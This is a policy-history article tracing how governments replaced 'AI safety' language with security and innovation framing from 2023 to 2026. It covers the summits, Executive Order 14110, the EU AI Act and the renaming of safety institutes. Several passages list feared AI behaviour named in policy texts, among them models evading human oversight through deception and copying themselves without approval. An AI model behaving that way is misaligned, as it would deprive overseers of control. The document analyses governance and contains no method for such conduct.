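# The retreat from safety language in national AI policy after 2024

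## What "safety" covered in government AI policy by the end of 2024

National AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, public bodies and international agreements that governments use to promote and restrain artificial intelligence. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments in Europe, North America and Asia focused much of that policy on the safety of the most capable systems. They met at an AI Safety Summit, founded AI safety institutes and collected safety commitments from companies. From early 2025, many of the same governments wrote instead about security, innovation and competitiveness. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, and the European Union set out to simplify rules it had just passed. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, called the shift a retreat. That description is open to dispute, because a government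 can stop using the word "safety" without stopping the work, or the reverse.

In government texts of 2023 and 2024, "AI safety" meant preventing harm from AI systems. The harms ranged from a biased decision about a tenant to biological weapons and a system that escapes its operators' control. Kraus notes that the label sometimes also included politically divisive subjects such as misinformation, diversity and climate change.

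### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" and "security" more narrowly than governments do. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), takes the distinction from technical standards. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The danger comes from failures, design defects, performance limits, operator mistakes and foreseeable misuse. Security is the protection of systems, data and assets against attackers, dishonest insiders and unauthorised access. Zhao borrows a rule from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security the harm the environment does to the system.

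A self-driving car has a safety problem if its cameras, though not faulty, perform too poorly in some conditions to keep people safe, and a security problem if an intruder takes over its software remotely. Safety engineers analyse hazards and failure rates, while security engineers model threats and try to break in. Safety and security also affect each other. An attack on a train's control system can disable the brakes, and an emergency maintenance password added for safety gives an attacker a way in. Zhao advises separating the concepts first and then studying how they interact, which is harder in Chinese because one word covers both.

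Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. If someone asks a chatbot for help growing a pathogen, this is a matter of safety under the rule, because nobody has attacked the chatbot and the harm runs from the system to the world. But a hostile person intends the harm, and security specialists look for intent. Loss of control (harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' instructions or escapes their oversight) needs no hostile human, yet a system that deceives its overseers has to be tested much as one would test defences against an adversary.

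Policy drafters mostly did not separate these senses of "safety". "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" was the stock phrase of 2023, probably in part because a defence official and a consumer regulator could both endorse it. President Joe Biden's executive order that year listed both cyberattack and the evasion of human control among the serious risks to security, the economy and public health that defined a dangerous model. Discrimination fits neither engineering sense well, but the same order set up an "AI safety program" for health care to record clinical errors, including harm through bias.

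Since 2025, governments have used "AI security" to mean protection against hostile use of AI, attacks on AI systems and other threats to national security, though the term's scope varies by government. A switch from "safety" to "security" therefore does not show which risks a government has dropped. "Security" easily covers misuse of AI for weapons and may or may not cover loss of control, while discrimination is the risk most likely to be left out.

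### Four levels and five types of risk

Five types of risk cover most of what governments put under "safety":

- misuse for weapons or cyberattack, where people use AI deliberately to do harm;
- loss of control;
- product failures, where a system does its job badly and hurts someone without anyone intending it, as when a medical tool misses a tumour;
- discrimination and other harm to rights, including privacy;
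- manipulation and false information.

A government can change course on each risk at four levels. *Wording* is what it calls its policy in titles, speeches and declarations. *Mandate* is the task it assigns to a body or sets out in law. *Instrument* is the duty, test or power it creates to carry out that task. *Practice* is the resulting spending, staffing, published work and enforcement. A government covers a risk when it assigns the task, creates a duty, test or power, and puts it into practice, whatever it calls the policy.

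A hypothetical government has an Office for AI Safety with fifty testers, ten for each of five types of risk. The office's founding law lists all five types and lets it demand models before their release. It publishes one report on each type every year. Three possible changes to this office illustrate the difference.

In the first case, the government changes only its name, to the Office for AI Security. The fifty testers keep working there, and the five reports are still published.

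In the second, the office keeps its name and budget, but parliament removes discrimination and false information from its mandate, and the director moves those twenty testers to the other three subjects. The office does more work on weapons than before, but it no longer covers two of the five risks.

In the third case, the office's name and the law stay the same, but the ten people who test for loss of control resign. The director does not replace them, and the office produces no report on that risk by the end of the year, so it covers only four of its five official risks.

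Someone reading only press releases would see a retreat in the first case, where nothing happened, and would miss the third. Governments also mix the cases, sometimes on the same day. Instruments can weaken on their own. If this office lost its power to demand models and had to ask for them, its task would stay the same, but its tests would depend on firms' cooperation. Practice is the hardest level to observe, because an office that works with intelligence agencies may test a great deal and publish little. A missing report is therefore evidence of lapsed work, but not proof.

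### The voluntary texts: Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A few days earlier, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had sorted the risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, into misuse, loss of control and societal harms. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, then agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

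The Bletchley Declaration used "safety" in two ways. One passage lists it alongside fairness, privacy, accountability and the mitigation of bias. The next paragraph refers to "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added disinformation as a risk that frontier systems might amplify. They also recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so the economic theme was present from the start. They resolved to study the risks together, to build policies that might differ from country to country, and to meet again. The declaration encouraged developers to be open about their plans but imposed no duties on them or on governments.

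The G7 group of rich democracies had finished its own text two days before the summit. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is dated 30 October. The full text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, has a more specific list of risks than the one from Bletchley. Developers were to check whether their systems could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had offensive cyber capabilities, could copy themselves or train other models, or could endanger health and safety when controlling physical equipment. The same list includes bias, breaches of privacy and disinformation, so it covers all five types of risk. One of the code's eleven actions concerns security in the engineers' sense, under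 which developers should guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and against their own staff. Adherence was voluntary, and the governments promised only to work on proposals for monitoring it.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, asked more of companies and was vaguer about risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. More joined before the next summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to do the following:

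1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so;
5. publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

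The companies did not list the severe risks, but ministers named some in a separate statement, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, including help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight through deception or unapproved replication. Governments also intended to work out shared thresholds, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as an "ambition" to develop proposals for discussion in France. Each company therefore chose its own thresholds and could revise its approach as long as it explained why.

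The Seoul commitments led companies to write safety frameworks, but the frameworks gave outsiders little basis for holding companies to them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found their commitments too vague to predict what a company would do, or to establish later whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent.

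### The binding texts: Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same day as the Hiroshima code. Only a short part of its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), bore directly on AI developers. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed, or that someone could easily modify to pose, a serious risk. The order's three examples of such a risk were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and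 evading human control through deception.

Companies had to report their training plans, the ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws. Until the government wrote its own guidance for such tests, the reports had to include the results of any related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, or self-replication. The provisional reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

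The order imposed only a duty to report, so a company could still release a model that did badly in every test.

Most of the rest of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, which is why AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying mainly to government. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Commerce Department was to write guidance on detecting and labelling AI-made content. On civil rights, Biden asked for guidance on tenant screening, hiring by federal contractors and the use of algorithms in public benefits, and he told the health department to plan for monitoring AI tools in hospitals. He could only encourage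 independent regulators to act. The order covered all five types of risk, with a compulsory duty on developers for the first two and mostly guidance for the others. It was also easy to undo, because any later president could revoke it, and the Federal Register (2025) refers to it as revoked in January 2025.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a statute and imposes much heavier requirements. It sorts AI by use and by capability. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It classes other systems as "high-risk", including safety components of regulated products and software that helps make decisions about jobs, credit, education, policing or welfare. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before sale.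 Lighter rules require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. Makers must test models that carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect these models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its preamble describes systemic risk partly in words taken from the Bletchley and Hiroshima texts, including references to self-replicating models and "unintended issues of control". In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) counted misuse and loss of control among the many risks that the Act was set to regulate.

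The Act was the most demanding AI law in the world, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching its bans, but none of its duties applied yet at the end of 2024. The bans were to take effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most high-risk duties in August 2026 or 2027. The EU later reopened this timetable.

### The safety institutes

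Governments used the term "safety institute" for a public body whose technical staff test advanced AI models, research how to test them, and advise officials. Such an institute is not a regulator and does not issue licences or fines. It normally sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce for which the government had announced £100 million in early 2023. The government presented the institute during the Bletchley summit, and Zhao summarises its task as evaluating risks from frontier models. Its broad initial remit covered capabilities useful for weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, the strength of models' safeguards, and effects on society. Kraus records that in 2023 it pledged to study bias and misinformation, which put two kinds of harm that have little to do with hostile attack inside the mandate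 of a body devoted mainly to extreme risks.

The American institute (US AISI), launched in the same month, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It took on much of the work Biden's order had assigned to NIST: guidelines for red-team tests and benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, for which the order named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The order also assigned work on labelling synthetic content to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. Its definition of red-teaming included bias by covering "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Neither institute had a statute of its own, so a minister or president could change its task without a vote.

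At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation between AI safety institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. In the autumn of 2024, the United States announced an international network of these institutes.

### Coverage at the end of 2024

Sorted by type of risk, the three largest programmes looked like this.

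| Risk | United States | European Union (duties passed, none yet applicable) | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Compulsory company reports; DNA screening as a condition of research grants; tests by US AISI | Testing and mitigation for models with systemic risk | Tests by AISI, with access by agreement |
| Loss of control | Compulsory company reports, including any tests for self-replication | Testing and mitigation for models with systemic risk | Tests by AISI, with access by agreement |
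| Product failures | Plans and guidance for health care and transport | Risk management and checks before sale | Left to existing regulators |
| Discrimination and other harm to rights | Guidance on housing, hiring and benefits | Some bans; duties for high-risk systems | Existing law; AISI's pledge to study bias |
| Manipulation and false information | Guidance on labelling AI-made content | Ban on harmful manipulation; labels for deepfakes | AISI's pledge to study misinformation |

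Practice lagged behind policy. Four leading developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeats a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given AISI that access by late April 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, concentrating on biology, cyberattack and software development. The institutes' founding documents included bias and false information, but their most prominent joint work hardly covered either. Some of the narrowing that people date to 2025 had therefore begun in practice while the institutes still had "safety" in their names.

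Governments had also started to change their wording. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title of the Seoul summit, and the leaders there set innovation and inclusivity beside it in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). France, the next host, went further. Pouget reported in July 2024 that a commission appointed by the French government had largely dismissed the gravest frontier risks as hype and suspected that they served to justify barriers against newcomers. The commission saw one American rule, which would require cloud providers to tell Washington when foreigners trained powerful models, as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and spy on them. Pouget called the British and American programme "securitization" while both governments still called it safety. France also left "safety" out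 of its invitation and called the Paris meeting, where the companies' frameworks were due, the AI Action Summit.

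## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the international statements after it

The French government had been moving away from the Bletchley agenda for more than a year when delegates arrived in Paris. Kraus recalls that in 2022 it proposed extending the EU's draft AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it had reversed its position, arguing in a joint paper with Germany and Italy that developers of such models should regulate themselves so that European firms could compete in a "global race of AI". According to Pouget, France almost caused the Act to fail over this, even though it also signed the Bletchley Declaration.

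The government-appointed commission that dismissed the gravest frontier risks as hype worried instead that a few firms would control AI, that the technology would disrupt work, and that languages and cultures would disappear. The head of that commission later organised the summit, and versions of all three worries appear in the summit's final statement. The French Foreign Ministry's official page on the event, *AI Action Summit*, gave the aim as finding scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI in the public interest.

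France also made the summit much larger. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from some 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. A meeting that large could hardly agree on anything detailed, but it suited a host seeking investment, and France announced investment pledges of more than €109 billion.

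### What the leaders said

President Emmanuel Macron spoke on 10 February 2025 about AI as a force for progress and France's plans to invest in it. He promoted French nuclear power for data centres with a joke at Donald Trump's expense, "plug, baby, plug", also reported in the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). He described a European model of AI that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS notes that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, on which the European Commission had based its AI policy since 2020.

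US Vice President JD Vance spoke the next day, three weeks after taking office. Reuters quoted his opening line, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, a warning reflected in the Los Angeles Times headline *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He mainly criticized European laws. He said the Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation" and the EU's data protection law drove small firms out of the market. Deseret News (2025) reported that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship".

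Vance did treat hostile governments' use of AI as a security threat. In the passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian states of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military strength, and promised to block them.

Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the next speech. Reporters took his departure as a sign of a transatlantic quarrel. The two sides did disagree about regulation, but von der Leyen, like Vance, spoke mostly about growth. She called leadership in AI "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of public money on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

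### The Paris statement and the two refusals

The summit's joint text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs. Its priorities are access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. Three projects came with them:

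- a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, founded by nine countries including France, India, Kenya and Germany;
- an observatory of AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency;
- a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The Paris statement uses the word "safety" four times, and its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on it. CSIS's judgment that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents is therefore too strong for this one. But the statement no longer describes what safety was supposed to prevent, and it doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The only harmful effect of AI that the signatories promised to "keep addressing" was damage to "information integrity", which means roughly false information and manipulation.

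The French presidency's press office released a first list of signatories that included 57 countries (Estonia appears twice), international bodies and a few private organisations, such as the AI company Hugging Face. Other tallies differ by a few names. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

A British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" (quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*) and did too little about the harder questions of national security. The word "security" does not appear in the statement. The American objections are known only from reports. According to CSIS, the Trump administration disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Neither country's reported objections were to the passages on safety.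 Within days of the summit, Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of its own institute.

### The thresholds from Seoul and the International AI Safety Report

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit, where governments hoped to discuss proposals for shared thresholds. CSIS found that many of the companies had done so, but none presented its framework in Paris, where they showed new products instead.

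The governments produced even less. The Paris statement contains no threshold, no definition of a severe risk and no plan for writing either. The signatories merely "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. In judging whether coverage shrank, this omission matters more than Vance's speech, because shared thresholds would have been an instrument that outsiders could use to judge every developer.

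The first International AI Safety Report, a British-backed attempt to summarize what scientists knew and disputed about the capabilities and risks of AI, came out shortly before the summit. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio coordinated the work of more than a hundred contributors. The report drew attention in Paris, though mostly outside the main hall. Bengio appeared at many of the roughly 100 side events, several of which dealt with the risks of frontier AI, particularly loss of control. The leaders' statement does not mention the report, although it endorses a separate scientific panel that the United Nations was planning.

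Many of the civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were dismayed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### The G7 and other forums in 2025

Four months later, the G7 leaders, including those of the United States and Britain, agreed on a text that does not contain the word "safety". The *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025), issued on 17 June under Canada's presidency, is mostly about getting governments and small businesses to use AI. The leaders launched an "AI Adoption Roadmap" and a "GovAI Grand Challenge", and asked ministers for a plan on energy by the end of the year. The main problems they acknowledged were pressure on electricity grids, challenges for the labour market and cultural industries, and the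 danger that poorer countries would be left out.

Kraus reads this as a turn to an almost exclusive focus on benefits, and he is right about the wording. But in the annex the leaders promised to publicise the framework through which companies report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. They thus kept a weak instrument that covers biological weapons and self-replicating models, though they named neither. When G7 technology ministers met in Montréal that December, the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) summed up their work on AI as "AI for growth".

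Kraus found a similar change of tone in defence circles. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI content in elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy had a section on misuse. A plan the alliance summarised in 2025 called for adopting new technology within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepting some "acquisition and procedural risks" to do so.

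### The network of safety institutes loses "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had adopted its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. The statement described the network's members as technical organisations that aimed to "advance AI safety". The European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* summarised their tasks as helping governments and societies understand the risks of advanced AI and proposing ways to reduce them.

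After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The official announcement, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not use the word "risk". It presents the change as a "re-focus" on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. Ministers now justified the testing on the grounds that wider use of AI requires public trust.

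The ten members stayed the same: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which outside evaluators can use to choose benchmarks, make results comparable across tests, and draw out a model's best performance so that they don't underestimate its abilities. The guidance builds on a document from NIST. Canada's institute published a companion piece on how much evaluators should disclose, which advises them to withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. The Canadian and Singaporean bodies still call themselves AI safety institutes. Members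 plan to cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in their next guidance.

The network's stated mandate narrowed, since members no longer mention proposing ways to reduce the risks they measure. The loss is smaller than the new name suggests, because most members had no power to impose a remedy anyway. The European Commission has that power over general-purpose models under the AI Act, which the renaming did not change. Reducing the risk that a model will help an attacker also requires a reliable measurement of how much it helps.

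### New Delhi, and the return of some risks in 2026

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the first of the series in the global South. The version of the summit's declaration on an Indian embassy's website (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed it.

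The wording of the New Delhi declaration makes the American signature easy to explain. The terms "inclusive", "diversity", "human rights" and "environment" do not appear, the preamble promises respect for national sovereignty, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, since the New Delhi text contains nothing on national security and is no clearer about global governance. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" only recognises that security in AI systems is important and that understanding its "potential security aspects" would help. The signatories took note of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that companies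 also made voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

Governments had stopped discussing catastrophic misuse together at the summits, but the G7's digital ministers took it up again three months later. The first section of the declaration they agreed in Paris on 29 May 2026 is called "Promoting Secure AI". The ministers recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and that systems may have design flaws. They also decided to start talks with members of the renamed network on making different methods of assessing AI risk comparable.

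The ministers used the word "safety" in that declaration only when discussing children online. But the UK government's web page for it, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists four topics, and the one that corresponds to the section "Promoting Secure AI" is "AI safety", the older term that the negotiators had kept out of that section.

Heads of government returned to the subject of frontier models at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The G7's *Leaders’ statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on them, in which the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to examine the opportunities and risks, including those for the financial system, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in the phrase "social safety nets". The leaders were reacting to events including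 the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software and might help attackers as well as defenders. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or companies access to advanced American models, after Trump had told Anthropic to deny access to foreigners.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as one of two priorities. The United Arab Emirates is to host the next summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they would rather end the summits and work through existing bodies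 such as those of the UN. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, rather than the summits, to decide whether the principles from New Delhi would become enforceable standards.

### The texts compared

The counts in the table cover the official English texts, including headings and annexes but not footnotes or lists of signatories. Only the exact words count, regardless of capitalization, so "safe", "secure", "innovative", "innovations" and "cybersecurity" are excluded, while "pro-innovation" is included.

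| Text | "safety" | "security" | "innovation" | Risks named | Main commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 4 | 0 | 3 | False information; digital divides; market concentration | Platform for public interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| G7 leaders, June 2025 | 0 | 4 | 7 | Strain on power grids; disruption and exclusion | Help for small firms and public services to adopt AI; energy plan |
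| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Unspecified "security aspects"; demand for energy and resources | None binding; notes voluntary platforms and guidelines |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | 4 | 2 | 10 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological misuse; design flaws; deceptive content; harm to children | Talks on comparing risk assessments; principles for protecting children |

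The ministers' declaration is about three times as long as the Paris statement, so its ten mentions of "innovation" are no more frequent per word than the three in the Paris statement. Of the four mentions of "security" in the G7 leaders' text, two refer to national security, one to jobs and one to energy. "Security" did not simply replace "safety" in these documents, and for a year after Paris no specific security risk replaced "safety" either.

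Loss of control, which governments had named at both Bletchley and Seoul, is absent from all four texts, as is bias. Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks was dropped in 2025 and restored in 2026. These omissions take away a shared basis on which officials from different countries could ask for more. They remove no legal duty, because none of these documents was ever binding, and the institutes could keep testing for a risk that their leaders had stopped mentioning.

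### Why the wording changed

Judging by the dates, French policy accounts for most of the change up to and including the Paris summit, and American policy for most of the change after it.

Kraus puts the Trump administration first among the causes but grants that it cannot explain everything. Trump won the election in November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. By then South Korea had dropped "safety" from its summit's title, and France had long since chosen "action" for its own. Kraus adds that, well before the American election, France was questioning the EU's AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring piece from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, credits Vance's speech with resetting the international debate. But the Council of the European Union's *End of written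 procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before he spoke. The French drafters might still have softened their text earlier in the hope of an American signature, but it would then be odd that they kept references to gender equality, linguistic diversity and several UN initiatives.

American influence is much easier to detect from the middle of 2025. The G7 needs the agreement of all its members, and when its digital ministers met in May 2026, the environmental effect of AI was a sticking point with the United States. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the final text dealt with this effect only as energy consumption. The New Delhi declaration also lacks the terms that Washington had disliked in Paris. Kraus suggests fear as another source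 of this influence. In February 2025 Trump issued an order that described tariffs as a possible response to foreign digital taxes and similar measures, and governments that wanted to avoid a trade fight had reason not to press for anything resembling AI regulation.

The timing of France's own turn fits well with its industrial interests. The French AI company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that year that the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Within months the government was opposing the rules for general-purpose models that it had once proposed. Pouget gives more weight to an older French wish for independence from American technology, preferably through open-source software. But that wish already existed in 2022, when France wanted those models regulated, so it cannot explain the reversal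 by itself, whereas the risk to a national company probably can. Mistral's interests do not explain why the G7 or the network of institutes changed their wording two years later.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and American technology shares fell heavily. The release came far too late to affect the design of the Paris summit. Rivalry with China was also older than R1, and late in 2024 a commission of the US Congress had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build more capable AI. But this rivalry did not rule out safety work. The Biden administration restricted chip exports while also running a safety programme and holding talks with China on AI risks. DeepSeek's success more likely strengthened a case for speed that the new administration already wanted to make.

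Some Republicans believed that "safety" was a polite word for censorship. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship. Vance's complaints in Paris about "so-called misinformation" reflected the same belief. It cannot have influenced France, but it helps to explain why the G7's 2026 text brought back the risks of AI helping with weapons and cyberattacks but not the risk of bias, which, unlike the other two, involves political speech. The explanation is imperfect, since the ministers also agreed to continue work on detecting deceptive AI-made content, though they presented this as a matter of transparency and fraud.

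Lobbying is the hardest cause to test by dates, because companies pressed for lighter rules throughout, including in 2023, when governments were adopting safety language. Kraus says that lobbying "likely" played a part, and that it became more persuasive as AI began to make money and people found it useful. In Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who believed AI products do more good than harm rose by ten percentage points in both France and Germany between 2022 and 2024.

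The growth of the summits, which owes little to Washington or Mistral, probably had an effect too. Bletchley brought together a small group of countries, many with advanced AI industries or institutes. Most of the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no frontier developer to supervise. Pouget observed in 2024 that the biggest worry about AI in many countries is missing out on it, so a declaration written for all of them was likely to be mainly about access.

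## Britain's institute after its change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The abbreviation, AISI, stayed the same. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A few paragraphs later, Kyle promised that its work "won't change". These two claims don't obviously fit together, so it is hard to tell from the announcement how much changed besides the name.

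Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change again in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He described the new name as a better label for priorities the team had "always focussed on", and used the present tense about bias, saying the team's work "doesn't centre on" it. But in a letter of the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) went back to the future tense, "will not focus". He added that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations, which implies that it had not always been in line with them.

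In the later statement and letter, Kyle also cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", which Britain must not ignore. The press release omits this risk, and all its examples involve a human wrongdoer: someone who builds a chemical weapon, attacks a computer network, commits fraud or makes images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who had read only the press release could reasonably have thought that loss of control had been dropped along with bias.

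Kyle's claims can all be true only if AISI did almost no work on bias before February 2025 and kept studying loss of control afterwards.

### How much work on bias there was

Bias was officially a substantial part of the institute's original remit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the effects on society that the institute would test for. The department also suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised work on "all the risks", including bias.

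The UK government was already less keen on tackling bias, discrimination and misinformation than it sounded. *AI Safety Summit*, its introduction to the Bletchley summit, had argued that other international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with them.

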